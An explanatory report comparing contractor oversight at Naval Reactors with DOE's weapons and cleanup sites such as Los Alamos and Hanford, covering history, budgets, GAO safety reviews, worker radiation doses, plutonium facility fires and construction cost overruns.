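# Why oversight of contractors worked better at Naval Reactors than at the Department of Energy's weapons sites

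## Two systems for running government nuclear sites through contractors

The United States government owns the laboratories and plants that produce its nuclear weapons and design its naval reactors, but companies and universities run them under contract. The laboratories that design reactors for submarines and aircraft carriers answer to Naval Reactors, a joint office of the Navy and the Department of Energy (DOE) responsible for every aspect of naval nuclear propulsion. The weapons sites, a much larger group of laboratories and current and former production plants, answer to other parts of DOE.

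Naval Reactors has long had a reputation for strict and technically competent supervision, while DOE's reputation is much worse. In the mid-2010s, a commission on DOE's laboratories reviewed more than 50 earlier reports and found much the same criticisms and recommendations in all of them, according to the National Academies' *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020). For decades, Congress had complained that the weapons sites could not finish large projects on time or on budget and had too many safety and security incidents.

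### Who owns, employs, pays and decides

The contracting model dates from the Second World War. According to the Department of Energy's *DOE Management and Operating Contracts Guide* (2025), no part of the federal government had the physicists to design an atomic bomb or the industrial engineers to manufacture one, so the Army Corps of Engineers managed the project and hired universities and companies to do the work. At Los Alamos in New Mexico, the government owned the land, buildings and equipment, while the University of California supplied the employees and managers. That division of labour, described in Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage*, still holds at the weapons laboratories. DOE calls a company or university that runs a site this way a management and operating contractor.

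The scientists and technicians are therefore employed by the contractor, not the civil service. But when DOE replaces a contractor, most of the workforce stays at the site and works for the new one. DOE generally requires the winning bidder to set up a subsidiary solely to run that site, and the parent company to guarantee the subsidiary's performance.

The government bears most of the financial risk. It reimburses the contractor's costs and usually pays a fee on top. Their accounts are unusually closely linked, with the contractor making payments from a special bank account and the Treasury covering them overnight. Since the late 1950s Congress has also indemnified contractors against public liability for nuclear accidents. In the early 1990s, after criticism from the General Accounting Office and others, DOE issued a rule to make contractors liable for negligence. It later rewrote much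 of that rule and now relies in part on a clause under which a contractor can lose some or all of its fee for specified failures.

It is less clear who gives the orders. The Department of Energy (DOE) says that it chooses the subject areas and objectives, and the contractor decides how best to meet them. In 1951 the Atomic Energy Commission, a forerunner of DOE, compared its relationship with contractors to an industrial company's relationship with its branch offices. Under the principles it set out, contractors had to accept that the Commission was legally responsible for the programme, would have full access to information about their work, and could exercise whatever control it found necessary. The Commission in turn accepted that its contractors were capable organisations and should use their own initiative and ingenuity as far as the law allowed.

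Those principles conflict, and they don't specify how much control is "necessary". Under the same kind of contract, a government office can practise technical direction, in which its own engineers set standards and approve the contractor's engineering decisions. It can also practise management oversight, in which it reviews the contractor's systems, paperwork and results and leaves most of the engineering to the contractor. The guide quotes a 1982 tax case in which the Supreme Court found that DOE's contractors had substantial autonomy under the government's general direction.

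Managers at the weapons laboratories and federal officials have argued for years over how far federal control should extend. According to the National Academies, the managers objected to micromanagement, excessive audits and intrusive approval requirements, while the officials complained that the laboratories cared too little about budgets and schedules, were slow to report bad news, and went around their overseers to lobby Congress.

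### One commission, then two lines of descent

Both systems developed inside the Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress created by a 1946 act and which took over from the wartime project in 1947. According to Davis's *GOCO History in DOE*, Congress chose a civilian agency after a long debate over whether soldiers or civilians should develop and produce nuclear weapons. The Commission kept the wartime contracting model. The Senate committee behind the act saw management contracts as a way to reconcile a government monopoly on bomb material with private enterprise.

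Naval Reactors began as a branch of both the Atomic Energy Commission and the Navy, largely through the efforts of Captain (later Admiral) Hyman Rickover. In December 1947 the Navy's senior officer signed a letter directing the Bureau of Ships, which was in charge of ship design, to work with the Commission, and Rickover persuaded his superiors to make him the liaison. In August 1948, again at his urging, the Navy set up a Nuclear Power Branch in the Bureau, according to War on the Rocks. The Commission had shown little interest until then. In 1949 it agreed to create a reactor development division that included a Naval Reactors Branch. Time's *The Man in Tempo 3* credits Rickover with suggesting the branch, which he then led. Because he held posts in both organisations, he could draft the Navy's requirement for a nuclear submarine and also run the Commission branch responsible for its reactor.

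Congress abolished the Commission in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulating civilian nuclear power, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and weapons production. DOE absorbed that agency in 1977. The operating contracts survived both reorganisations. DOE also inherited its predecessors' naval propulsion work under its founding act, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *About... Office of Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors*.

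The last large change came in October 1999, when Congress passed a law creating the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a separately organised agency within DOE that has run the weapons programme since 2000. The same law transferred Naval Reactors' national security functions to NNSA, according to a note in Justia's *2021 US Code* (2021). Naval Reactors is now formally one of NNSA's four mission offices, alongside those for weapons, nonproliferation and counterterrorism. Its director reports to the Energy Secretary through the NNSA Administrator but also has direct access to the Secretary, under the statute reproduced in OpenJurist's *50 USC 2406*. The director also keeps the responsibilities that a 1982 executive order assigned to the post.

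### Naval Reactors and its four sites

Naval Reactors is responsible for researching, designing, building, operating, maintaining and disposing of naval reactor plants, and for selecting and training their operators. Two laboratories do the design work and nothing else: Bettis, near Pittsburgh, and Knolls, near Schenectady, New York. Together they employ nearly 8,000 engineers, scientists, technicians and support staff, according to the Department of Energy's *Powering the Navy*.

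Knolls also runs prototype reactors at the Kesselring Site in West Milton, New York. These are land-based propulsion plants where engineers can test new equipment under realistic conditions and sailors can learn to operate a reactor before they go to sea. Only one still operates, and the Department of Energy's *Naval Reactors FY 2027 Congressional Justification* describes the defuelling and shutdown of a second. The fourth site, the Naval Reactors Facility, is within the Idaho National Laboratory. Staff there receive and examine spent fuel from ships, and designers use the results to check whether reactor cores aged as expected.

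These four sites make up the Naval Nuclear Laboratory. Its contractor is Fluor Marine Propulsion, a subsidiary of the engineering company Fluor. In October 2026 the Navy awarded the firm a contract modification worth $2.41 billion (Obando, 2026, *Fluor subsidiary nabs $2.4B Navy nuclear contract*). About 47% of the work will take place in Pittsburgh, 45% in Schenectady and 8% in Idaho Falls. The contract reimburses costs and adds a fixed fee.

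The people who design naval reactors work for a private company, as do the people who design warheads. The difference is in the role of headquarters. On a page written for the public, Naval Reactors says that a small government staff with nuclear expertise makes all the major technical decisions on design, procurement, operations, maintenance and training. Its engineers write the standards and specifications, and its representatives at each laboratory and shipyard watch the work. This is very extensive technical direction, though the office is describing itself.

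Naval Reactors also supervises work outside the laboratories. Another contractor, Bechtel Plant Machinery, buys major reactor components and manages their quality control. Two private and four public shipyards, with about 70,000 employees, build or maintain the ships. One office therefore oversees a reactor from its design to the handling of its spent fuel, whereas no single office oversees the weapons sites' work from start to finish.

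### Los Alamos and Hanford

Los Alamos was founded in 1943 as the wartime bomb design laboratory, and it still designs nuclear weapons. It covers almost 40 square miles of DOE land and has nearly 900 facilities, 13 of them nuclear, according to the laboratory's *About the Lab*. Its contractor is now Triad National Security. The laboratory also made the first plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, in 1945, and has produced them in limited numbers at various times since. NNSA has directed it to build up the capacity to make at least 30 a year by 2030, according to the laboratory's history of pit production. It also carries out a broad programme of other national security science, and neither Bettis nor Knolls has a comparable mix of work.

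The government founded Hanford, in southeast Washington State, in 1943 to make plutonium. The site produced nearly two-thirds of the plutonium in the US weapons stockpile, according to the Department of Energy's *Hanford Site*. In 1989 its mission changed from national security to environmental cleanup. Contractors there now treat contaminated groundwater, dispose of old buildings, and deal with the radioactive and chemical waste that plutonium production left in underground tanks. They are also building plants to turn tank waste into glass. The Washington State Department of Ecology's *Cleanup Catchup* (2025) gives 2086 as the expected completion date, assuming Congress fully funds the work.

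Hanford is under DOE's Office of Environmental Management, the department's cleanup office, rather than NNSA. The cleanup office oversees the site through a field office, meaning the government staff stationed at a contractor-run site. Hanford had two such offices until they merged on 1 October 2024 (Department of Energy, 2024). Congress had created the second in the late 1990s to concentrate on the tank waste. The contracts also differ. When weapons production ended at sites such as Rocky Flats in Colorado, DOE moved away from the management and operating contract towards forms aimed at finishing a cleanup, which keep only some of its features.

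"DOE oversight" thus covers more than one chain of command. Orders reach Los Alamos through NNSA and Hanford through the cleanup office, and both offices have work at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The cleanup office also works at Naval Reactors' sites. Houston (2026), the director of Naval Reactors, told a Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Admiral William Houston* that his office had about $7 billion in environmental liabilities and that DOE's cleanup office was working at all four of its laboratory sites. A fault at Hanford is therefore stronger evidence about the cleanup office than about NNSA, and Naval Reactors has handed some of its own cleanup to that same office.

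### Size and budget

The systems differ greatly in scale. The site budgets below come from the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification Laboratory Tables* (2026) and the department's Hanford page. The overall figure for NNSA comes from *National Nuclear Security Administration*, an October 2026 study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The workforce count for Los Alamos comes from the laboratory's own *Laboratory economic impact FY 2025* (2026).

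| Organisation or site | Overseer | Budget, fiscal year 2026 | Contractor workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Reactors | Navy and DOE jointly, within NNSA | $2.13 billion from DOE | Nearly 8,000 at Bettis and Knolls |
| NNSA as a whole | DOE | About $25 billion, including Naval Reactors | About 70,000 |
| Los Alamos | NNSA | $5.13 billion | 16,487 (fiscal year 2025) |
| Hanford | DOE's cleanup office | About $3.35 billion | More than 13,000 |

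Los Alamos alone has well over twice the DOE budget of Naval Reactors. The Naval Reactors budget includes $623 million for Bettis, $652 million for Knolls and $679 million for the Idaho facility. The Idaho figure is inflated by the construction of a new building for handling spent fuel. The comparison with Los Alamos somewhat understates the size of the naval programme, because the DOE budget excludes the Navy's own spending on propulsion plants.

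The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has requested $32.8 billion for fiscal year 2027, including $27.44 billion for the weapons stockpile and the sites that support it and $2.39 billion for Naval Reactors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*. NNSA puts the increase over the previous year at $3.5 billion. That implies a 2026 total of about $29 billion, which includes money from a tax law on top of the ordinary appropriation of about $25 billion. Washington State's ecology department, which regulates the Hanford cleanup, calculated that keeping it on its legal schedule in 2026 would cost $6.15 billion, nearly twice what Congress provided.

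The government staffs are small by comparison. DOE's budget pays for 246 approved federal posts at Naval Reactors, and the office filled an average of 230 of them in fiscal year 2025. These figures exclude Navy personnel. NNSA's federal workforce peaked at 1,991 early in fiscal year 2025 and had fallen by 236, or 11.9%, by the second quarter of fiscal year 2026. GAO attributes the fall to retirements, resignations and very limited hiring, which affected occupations including nuclear engineers and contract specialists.

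### What the shared model cannot explain

Both systems use contractors, so contractor operation alone cannot explain why one has the better reputation. The same is true of other features they share, such as government ownership, cost reimbursement, and a workforce outside the civil service. Being part of NNSA doesn't explain the difference either, because Naval Reactors and Los Alamos both are. Any of these features might still matter in combination with something else. For example, contractor operation could be harmless under an overseer who understands the engineering and risky under one who does not, but then the explanation has to include the overseer.

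The two systems differ in how the government oversees its contractors. Naval Reactors answers to the Navy as well as to DOE, and its headquarters claims authority over engineering decisions. An independent safety board advises DOE on the weapons sites but has no role in naval reactors. The work also differs. Naval Reactors looks after one family of machines for one customer, while Los Alamos combines research with plutonium manufacture and Hanford has to clean up after a production programme that began in 1943. The question is how large the gap in safety, cost and schedule is, and how much of it comes from Naval Reactors' oversight rather than its narrower task.

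## The safety and environmental record of each system

The safety records are easiest to compare around 1991, when GAO reported on both systems within five months. Its review of Naval Reactors began with allegations that workers at the Knolls laboratory had received too much radiation, that reactor designs were unsafe, and that the laboratory had mishandled asbestos and hazardous waste. In August 1989 the chairman of a House subcommittee asked for a comprehensive review, partly because outsiders had seldom been able to examine the programme. GAO (1991) conducted the review between January 1990 and February 1991, with full access to the programme's records.

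### GAO's 1991 review of Naval Reactors

GAO sent a notice to more than 4,000 employees of Knolls and its subcontractors, asking anyone who knew of a problem to contact its Albany office on weekends or after working hours. It then investigated the specific claims it received. It reviewed exposure information back to 1967 and checked the monitoring results against the files of 153 workers, whom the auditors chose by judgment, not at random. A GAO nuclear engineer studied the reactor designs. The team also read more than 1,700 of the roughly 12,000 incident reports staff had written since the prototype reactors began operating. GAO's health and safety manager toured all but one of the sites and took 57 air samples, which a commercial laboratory tested for asbestos.

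GAO had investigated similar complaints once before, in a much less thorough review than the one in 1991. Two former instructors at the Windsor prototype in Connecticut made 17 allegations of safety and health violations, and GAO (1980) found that five involved breaches of procedure. None of the five exposed anyone to radiation, though one could have caused a serious injury. The auditors arrived about a year after the events and had to rely on the site's own records and staff, so they qualified their findings.

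It found no basis for the claims of unsafe conditions. Since 1967 nobody had received more than the federal limit of 5 rem in a year, and since 1984 nobody had exceeded the programme's own limit of 2 rem. (The rem is a unit of radiation dose. People in the United States receive about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources.) Naval Reactors puts the last dose above 2 rem earlier, in 1979.

The starting year matters because Naval Reactors adopted the 5 rem annual limit in 1967. *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Tyson, 2026), compiled for the programme, lists 140 annual doses above 5 rem between 1958 and 1966, including 58 at the prototype and Idaho sites in 1965 alone. Federal rules then allowed 3 rem in a quarter and a lifetime total that rose by 5 rem for each year of age past 18. According to Naval Reactors, nobody exceeded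 the lifetime limit, and 14 people exceeded the quarterly one, the last of them in 1973. Some early workers therefore received doses that the programme later prohibited, but it adopted an annual limit seven years before the Atomic Energy Commission did.

GAO found some weaknesses in the dose records. It looked at 16 incidents at Bettis in which workers might have inhaled or swallowed radioactive material, and found that none had. In five of the incidents, Naval Reactors had decided that the workers' external doses might have been higher than first reported and raised the figures. Subcontractors employed these workers and kept their permanent records elsewhere. GAO confirmed that the employer and DOE had received the corrections but did not check the permanent records.

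GAO found that the nine prototype reactors had run for a combined 247 reactor-years without an accident that degraded their fuel. Most of the incidents it read about were minor, such as blown fuses, loose wires and trainees' mistakes. The record is good but not very long. If fuel-damaging accidents happened once every 80 reactor-years on average, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of none in 247.

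The seven prototypes then operating also had less combined power than one typical commercial reactor, and they seldom ran at full power during training. GAO's engineer concluded that they would meet the intent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety criteria once Naval Reactors finished a set of upgrades in mid-1991. One reactor in Idaho did not directly meet the Commission's siting rules, because a hypothetical severe accident would have given people at the site boundary too high a dose. The Commission accepted it on the grounds that almost nobody lived nearby and the emergency plans were sufficient.

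The record on asbestos was worse. None of the 57 air samples contained a significant amount, but GAO's inspector saw torn pipe insulation and other exposed asbestos. In 1986, Navy personnel spent three months removing asbestos at the Kesselring Site under Knolls' direction, in air that exceeded the federal exposure limit. A board of five Naval Reactors representatives blamed fundamental weaknesses in how Knolls planned, performed and controlled the work. Knolls then remodelled its asbestos programme on its radiological controls, which suggests it had been less careful with asbestos than with radiation. According to GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1991), Naval Reactors also approved a ten-year, $68 million programme to remove or stabilise asbestos at all its facilities.

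GAO considered current waste handling acceptable. It traced 17 shipments of radioactive waste and 61 of chemical waste through the paperwork and found no gaps. But Knolls and Kesselring had buried chemicals in landfills until 1978, and one landfill at Bettis was in use until 1987. Groundwater at Bettis contained tetrachloroethylene, a solvent, at levels above drinking-water standards, and Pennsylvania issued a notice of violation in July 1990. At Knolls, iron and manganese in the groundwater exceeded New York's drinking-water standards, and levels of lead, chromium and vinyl chloride were elevated. The laboratories said that nobody drank the groundwater in either area. Small amounts of radioactivity had also left the Bettis site in rainwater and liquid releases. At the Idaho site, Bettis had identified 68 potentially hazardous areas, 38 of which needed no action.

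Some of the contamination at Knolls came from another Atomic Energy Commission project, which researched plutonium separation there in the early 1950s. The project contaminated two buildings and underground tanks, and its leaking drums polluted the soil. The landfills, however, belonged to the naval programme. Naval Reactors was strict about radiation, but its laboratories buried chemicals in the ground, as much of American industry did at the time. The cleanup is unfinished.

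### What GAO found at the weapons sites

GAO was far more critical of DOE. *Better Oversight Needed For Safety And Health Activities At DOE's Nuclear Facilities* (1982) reprints GAO's August 1981 conclusion that DOE's safety programme could not assure workers of safe conditions. GAO also found that DOE did not know how well its sites had prepared for a nuclear accident, had done little to check whether older facilities met current safety standards, and relied heavily on the contractors' own figures for radioactive releases. Some safety reviews had missed existing hazards, and DOE officials acknowledged that their safety staff lacked technical expertise.

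GAO wanted DOE to make its safety staff independent of the managers responsible for production. It also suggested that Congress have the Nuclear Regulatory Commission examine a range of DOE's nuclear facilities.

DOE replied that GAO had ignored an excellent safety record. GAO accepted that DOE's record was at least as good as that of most industries, but said this was no reason for complacency. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania had shown that a lack of earlier accidents did not prove a safety programme was excellent. The same caution applies to the naval prototypes' 247 reactor-years. In 1991, though, GAO examined Naval Reactors' procedures as well as its accident history, and found the procedures adequate, whereas it had found DOE's inadequate.

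By 1988, the safety of some reactors was in serious doubt. In *Environmental, Safety, and Health Oversight of the Department of Energy's Operations*, Fultz, a senior GAO official, told a House subcommittee that the reactors at Savannah River might not have been able to cool their cores in a serious accident. The contractor had reduced their power in autumn 1986. DOE reduced it again after the National Academy of Sciences found the first cut insufficient, and one reactor's power came down a third time in February 1988. Hanford's N-Reactor had recently shut down after more than a year of debate about its safety.

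Fultz also described high levels of radioactive and hazardous contamination in groundwater at numerous DOE sites, some of which had reached drinking water sources. GAO had by then published several reports on waste at individual sites, including one in 1986 on unresolved waste management problems at Hanford, where some underground tanks had leaked. GAO expected fixing DOE's safety and environmental problems to cost tens of billions of dollars, and had heard estimates as high as $100 billion.

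GAO again called for independent oversight. DOE had just appointed an advisory committee on nuclear safety, but GAO objected that the committee was not independent enough and could not make DOE act on its recommendations. Later that year, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (the Safety Board, or DNFSB), which also can only advise DOE.

In March 1991 DOE was still trying to restart the Savannah River reactors. It had planned to have the first running by September 1990 but now expected to do so in the summer of 1991, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1991). The startup test programme was late, scheduled work had taken longer than planned, and there were new maintenance requirements and environmental and fire protection problems. DOE and contractor officials recognised that improving attitudes to safety would take a long time and might not be complete before the restart.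 DOE expected to spend $3.2 billion on restarting and operating the reactors between 1989 and 1993.

GAO's findings on the two systems are only partly comparable, because in 1981 it mostly examined how DOE supervised safety across the country, while in 1991 it inspected the naval sites themselves. Groundwater contamination is also a poor test of oversight at the time, since both systems were dealing with waste from earlier decades and the weapons programme had produced far more of it.

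The two systems' reactors allow a closer comparison, and none of them needed a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. At Savannah River, there was serious doubt whether operators could cool the core in an emergency. GAO looked for similar problems at the naval prototypes and found none, although these small training reactors have much less heat to remove.

### Worker doses in the latest reports

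Both systems publish average worker doses every year, but DOE's average covers only people who had a measurable dose, while Naval Reactors' covers everyone it monitored. *U.S. Department of Energy Occupational Radiation Exposure Report for CY 2024* (Hagemeyer and Holcomb, 2026) gives an average of 0.057 rem in 2024 for the 16,308 people with a measurable dose. Dividing DOE's total dose by all 84,969 people monitored gives 0.011 rem, about two and a half times the 0.004 rem average at Naval Reactors' DOE sites.

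The table applies the naval method to both systems, using figures from Hagemeyer and Holcomb and from Mueller and colleagues. The total is the sum of all individual doses.

| Organisation or site, 2024 | People monitored | Total dose (person-rem) | Average per person monitored (rem) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Reactors' DOE sites | 5,530 | 23.9 | 0.004 |
| All DOE sites in the department's report | 84,969 | 926.8 | 0.011 |
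| Los Alamos | 15,000 | 327.7 | 0.022 |
| Savannah River | 7,987 | 178.8 | 0.022 |
| Pantex (weapons assembly, Texas) | 4,949 | 34.2 | 0.007 |
| Y-12 (uranium processing, Tennessee) | 8,216 | 52.2 | 0.006 |
| Hanford | 10,460 | 43.9 | 0.004 |

The average radiation dose at Hanford is about the same as at the naval sites, despite Hanford's much worse reputation. The averages at Los Alamos and Savannah River are about five times higher, and the two sites together account for more than half of DOE's total dose. All of these averages are far below the 0.3 rem a year that people receive from natural sources.

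An average dose also depends on how many low-risk people an organisation monitors. DOE monitors more people than its rules require. Naval Reactors' figures include sailors who train at its prototypes, who make up more than half of the roughly 196,000 people it has monitored at these sites since 1958. Leaving them out raises the average lifetime dose from about 0.27 to about 0.6 rem. The naval figures omit doses received on ships and in shipyards, which Naval Reactors also oversees and where those sailors get most of their exposure.

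Changes in radiation dose over time are also hard to interpret. DOE's total dose fell by 89% between 1986 and 2024, which the department links to the end of Cold War weapons production. Naval Reactors' total fell by 96% over the same period, from 611 to 23.9 person-rem, but the program had seven prototype reactors operating in 1991 and has only one today.

Counting the people who received relatively high doses is more useful, because monitoring extra low-risk staff does not change that number. In 2024, 177 people at DOE received 0.5 rem or more, and 12 of them received at least 1 rem. Nobody at Naval Reactors' sites reached 0.5 rem in 2025, though about a dozen people would have if doses there had followed DOE's pattern. The fairest measure is probably how many workers exceed 2 rem a year, the level both systems try to keep everyone below. Nobody in the naval programme has exceeded it since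 1979, while one person at DOE did between 2020 and 2024.

Internal contamination, from radioactive material that gets inside the body, is much harder to compare because most of the difference between the two systems reflects the type of work. At DOE, 1,419 people had a measurable internal dose in 2024. Naval Reactors has recorded only 27 cases above its own, very low reporting threshold since 1980. Uranium at Y-12, where workers process the enriched metal, accounted for 97% of DOE's internal dose. The naval laboratories handle only small quantities of fuel, and the fuel in a prototype stays sealed inside elements built to survive combat.

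### The plutonium facility at Los Alamos

Averages are also a poor guide to rare accidents, which are the main worry at the plutonium facility at Los Alamos. According to Insurance Journal (2018), the facility shut down in 2013 for more than a year after problems complying with rules meant to prevent a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Such a reaction can start if workers bring too much plutonium together, and it can fatally irradiate anyone nearby. In 2014 a drum of waste from the laboratory burst in an underground repository. The Safety Board's reports for roughly the first half of 2018 described at least six contamination events at Los Alamos, all reported by the laboratory itself.

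The one DOE worker who exceeded 2 rem was also at this facility. In June 2020 a glove failed in a glove box, a sealed enclosure with built-in gloves for handling dangerous material. The worker inhaled plutonium and received a total dose of 3.0 rem for the year. That was below the 5 rem limit, but plutonium collects in bone, and the estimated dose to the bone surface over the next 50 years was 118.5 rem, above the 50 rem limit for a single organ. Nobody at Naval Reactors' DOE sites has received more than a tenth of the federal limit for internal exposure since 1972.

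The facility has also had four fires in glove boxes since the start of 2023. Nuclear News' *Fire in glovebox at LANL plutonium facility sparks safety discussion* (2026) describes each of them:

- On 9 January 2023, a disc of grit paper caught fire as workers moved it between glove boxes. The flame went out by itself, and nobody notified the fire department.
- On 6 November 2023, there was a flash and a fire while workers were pulverising old material.
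- On 27 March 2025, a saw blade sparked and caught fire as workers cut samples.
- On 15 June 2026, a resin caught fire in a furnace that staff had left running, under a permit to leave it unattended.

No one was injured or contaminated in the last fire, and the resin contained no nuclear material, according to DNFSB's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026). Engineers judged that the box could still contain the residues inside it. Staff did not yet know why the resin had ignited. The planned furnace temperature should have been well below the resin's ignition point.

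The Safety Board's inspectors at Los Alamos were more worried about the pattern. They considered all four fires preventable. In three cases, including the latest, the work had changed in ways that introduced new fire hazards, and nobody had evaluated them. Most glove boxes in the facility lack the automatic fire suppression that DOE's standards call for. Around 2017, site managers decided to rely instead on detailed fire hazard evaluations, in which a specialist identifies what could burn and how to prevent it. In March 2026, according to DNFSB, the federal overseers at NNSA's field office refused to accept a recent glove box evaluation, partly because it had not identified hazards adequately.

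Another fire broke out in October 2026, at the Savannah River National Laboratory. Officials stopped incoming traffic and restricted air and rail service nearby, according to ABC News' *Fire briefly triggers emergency at South Carolina lab* (2026). *Fire at South Carolina nuclear site triggers emergency but no contamination found* (Tucker and Winkie, 2026) reported that crews put out the fire and that officials found no contamination outside the facility.

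These events are hard to compare with Naval Reactors' record. Bettis and Knolls do not manufacture plutonium parts and use plutonium only in isolated, specially controlled operations, so this kind of accident has fewer chances to happen there. The public also learns much less about minor incidents at the naval sites. The Safety Board has inspectors at Los Alamos and has published their weekly reports, but it has no role at Bettis or Knolls. If a disc of grit paper briefly caught fire at Bettis, outsiders would probably never hear of it. The Safety Board has paused publication of the weekly reports since July 2026, so less information about Los Alamos is now available as well.

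Still, staff changed a job without checking for new fire hazards, a failure to control work that could happen at any industrial site, with or without plutonium. The nearest naval example in GAO's review is the asbestos removal at Kesselring in 1986, where investigators also blamed poor planning and control. Naval Reactors sent in a board, Knolls rewrote its procedures, and GAO found no significant asbestos in the air four years later. At Los Alamos, inspectors found the same failure to control work behind three fires. Knolls did correct the fault, though it had the easier task and one asbestos job is limited evidence for a comparison.

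## The cost and schedule record of each system

Accidents are rare and hard to compare, but every large construction project at these sites has a budget and a deadline. Before construction starts, a senior official approves a baseline, which sets the project's scope, cost and completion date and includes a reserve for foreseeable risks. If the project later cannot meet its baseline, officials approve a new one, which is called rebaselining. A project that has doubled in cost can then appear to be on budget, so the overruns below compare the latest estimate with the original baseline.

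Congress requires the head of NNSA to notify its defence committees within 30 days of finding that a project's cost will pass 125% of its original baseline, and to send an assessment of the causes later. In September 2025, GAO found that NNSA should have reported cost growth on seven construction projects but had sent notices and assessments for only two.

GAO has considered DOE's contract management a high-risk area since 1990, when it judged that DOE's poor record of managing and overseeing contractors left the department open to fraud, waste, abuse and mismanagement. In 2009 it narrowed the listing to NNSA and the cleanup office, according to GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026). Both were still on the list in February 2025, when GAO found that NNSA had met only one of the five criteria for removal, commitment from its leaders, and had partly met the other four.

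### NNSA's construction projects

In June 2025, NNSA had 16 projects that had approved baselines and would each cost at least $100 million. Their combined overrun was $4.8 billion, up from $2.1 billion in 2023, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026). The delays to individual projects added up to 30 years, up from 9.

The original baselines add up to $14.2 billion, so the portfolio was 34% over budget. That figure probably understates the overruns. Six of the 16 projects showed no overrun, but NNSA was already revising the baselines of three of them, and the other three had only recently started to report results. The remaining ten were 52% over budget combined. NNSA aims to finish 90% of its projects within 10% of their cost baselines, but nine of the 16 were already more than 20% over.

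NNSA officials gave GAO several reasons. The contractors running the sites had managed projects badly, their suppliers and subcontractors had performed poorly, and equipment and materials had become more expensive.

Almost 80% of the overrun came from two buildings of the Uranium Processing Facility at Y-12 in Tennessee. Their combined cost rose from $5.9 billion to $9.7 billion, and their completion date moved from December 2025 to January 2032. NNSA blamed the site contractor, which had forecast costs and schedules badly and replanned the work so often that the project's performance was hard to track. The contractor had also left incentives and penalties out of important subcontracts, and services, materials and equipment arrived late. Y-12 will have to keep using an old building until the new facility starts operating in 2034.

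Without those two buildings, NNSA's overrun falls to 12%. The total therefore depends heavily on one very large project, and most others have done much better.

However, overruns don't include cost growth before officials approve a baseline, and that growth has sometimes been large. NNSA first expected the main building of a new plutonium plant at Savannah River to cost between $6.9 billion and $11.1 billion, but it may now cost more than $22 billion. The estimate for a lithium plant at Y-12 has risen from at most $1.5 billion to more than $6 billion. Neither project had a baseline in June 2025, so neither is included in the $4.8 billion.

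### Naval Reactors' spent fuel project

Naval Reactors has only one project of this size with a baseline, the Spent Fuel Handling Recapitalization Project in Idaho. It will replace a 1950s facility that cannot unload the long containers used for aircraft carrier fuel since 2016, so unprocessed fuel is accumulating in dry storage. Naval Reactors expects to clear the backlog in the early 2040s.

The project's estimated cost has risen from $1,687 million to $4,533 million, an overrun of 169%. The largest percentage overrun among NNSA's 16 projects was 97%, on a uranium processing project at Y-12.

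| Project, June 2025 | Original baseline | Latest estimate | Overrun | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA's 16 projects | $14.2 billion | $19.1 billion | 34% | 30 years in total |
| Uranium Processing Facility (two main buildings) | $5.9 billion | $9.7 billion | 64% | About 6 years |
| Naval spent fuel project | $1.7 billion | $4.5 billion | 169% | About 6 years |

In dollars, the naval overrun is 59% of the combined overrun on all 16 NNSA projects. GAO did not make this comparison. It left naval projects out of its assessment because they are not directly subject to DOE's project management order, which makes their estimates harder to assess reliably. It gave their figures in an appendix.

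Naval Reactors began construction in September 2018 and revised the baseline three times in the next four years. The dates and causes below come mostly from GAO's *Naval Reactors* (2024). Fluor Marine Propulsion, the contractor that runs the naval laboratories, gave the causes, and its explanation for the last increase dates from July 2023, before the latest estimate.

| Date of estimate | Cost | Completion | Causes given by the contractor |
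|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | $1.69 billion | Mid-2025 | Original baseline |
| October 2019 | $2.06 billion | Mid-2026 | Trouble attracting subcontractors in a busy construction market |
| July 2021 | $2.33 billion | Mid-2026 | The pandemic and unexpected ground conditions |
| October 2022 | $3.0 billion | Late summer 2028 | Poor concrete work and the need to replace a subcontractor |
| June 2025 | $4.53 billion | September 2031 | Repairs to the foundation and delay in placing the last major subcontract |

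The naval project's first increase, of 22%, came only 13 months after the original baseline, before the pandemic began. Naval Reactors could not have prevented the pandemic, but the Uranium Processing Facility faced much the same disruption and inflation, since it was due for completion within six months of the naval project. Its percentage overrun was less than half as large.

The problems with the concrete reflected a failure of oversight. Fluor had hired the engineering company Jacobs to manage construction, and another company poured the foundation. Jacobs audited the concrete company in early 2022 and made 26 findings against it. The company had repeatedly failed to identify the quality requirements that applied to its work. The foundation had cracks, and work stopped for about four months.

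Fluor had already reported in April 2020 that the construction subcontractor was slow to correct quality problems. It reported much the same in September 2023, when some corrections were one or two years overdue.

Naval Reactors relied on Fluor to work out why costs kept rising, and Fluor's project managers signed every assessment. GAO objected that a company could not be objective about its own management. DOE's project management order requires an independent analysis of the causes when a project breaches its baseline. Naval Reactors follows its own version of the order, which omits this requirement. Naval Reactors officials told GAO that they supervised the contractors intrusively and did not need outsiders to do it.

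On the spent fuel project, Naval Reactors left the formal analysis and most of the routine quality audits to its contractors, which looks more like management oversight than technical direction. It responded quite differently to the asbestos removal at Kesselring, where it sent in its own board.

The estimates had weaknesses too. Naval Reactors had not obtained an independent cost estimate for the 2022 baseline or analysed the risks to the schedule. Its analysis of cost risks relied largely on expert judgement, with little historical data. Officials explained that the fleet's needs had determined the completion date, so they treated delay as unacceptable and budgeted extra money to avoid it, but the project was still delayed and became more expensive.

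NNSA, replying on behalf of Naval Reactors, accepted all six of GAO's recommendations but said it had already analysed the causes objectively and assessed the quality programme independently. It also argued that the contractors' own checks had caught the faults early enough to avoid major rework. GAO disagreed that the analyses were independent. It lists all six recommendations as open, though its notes on them date from November 2024.

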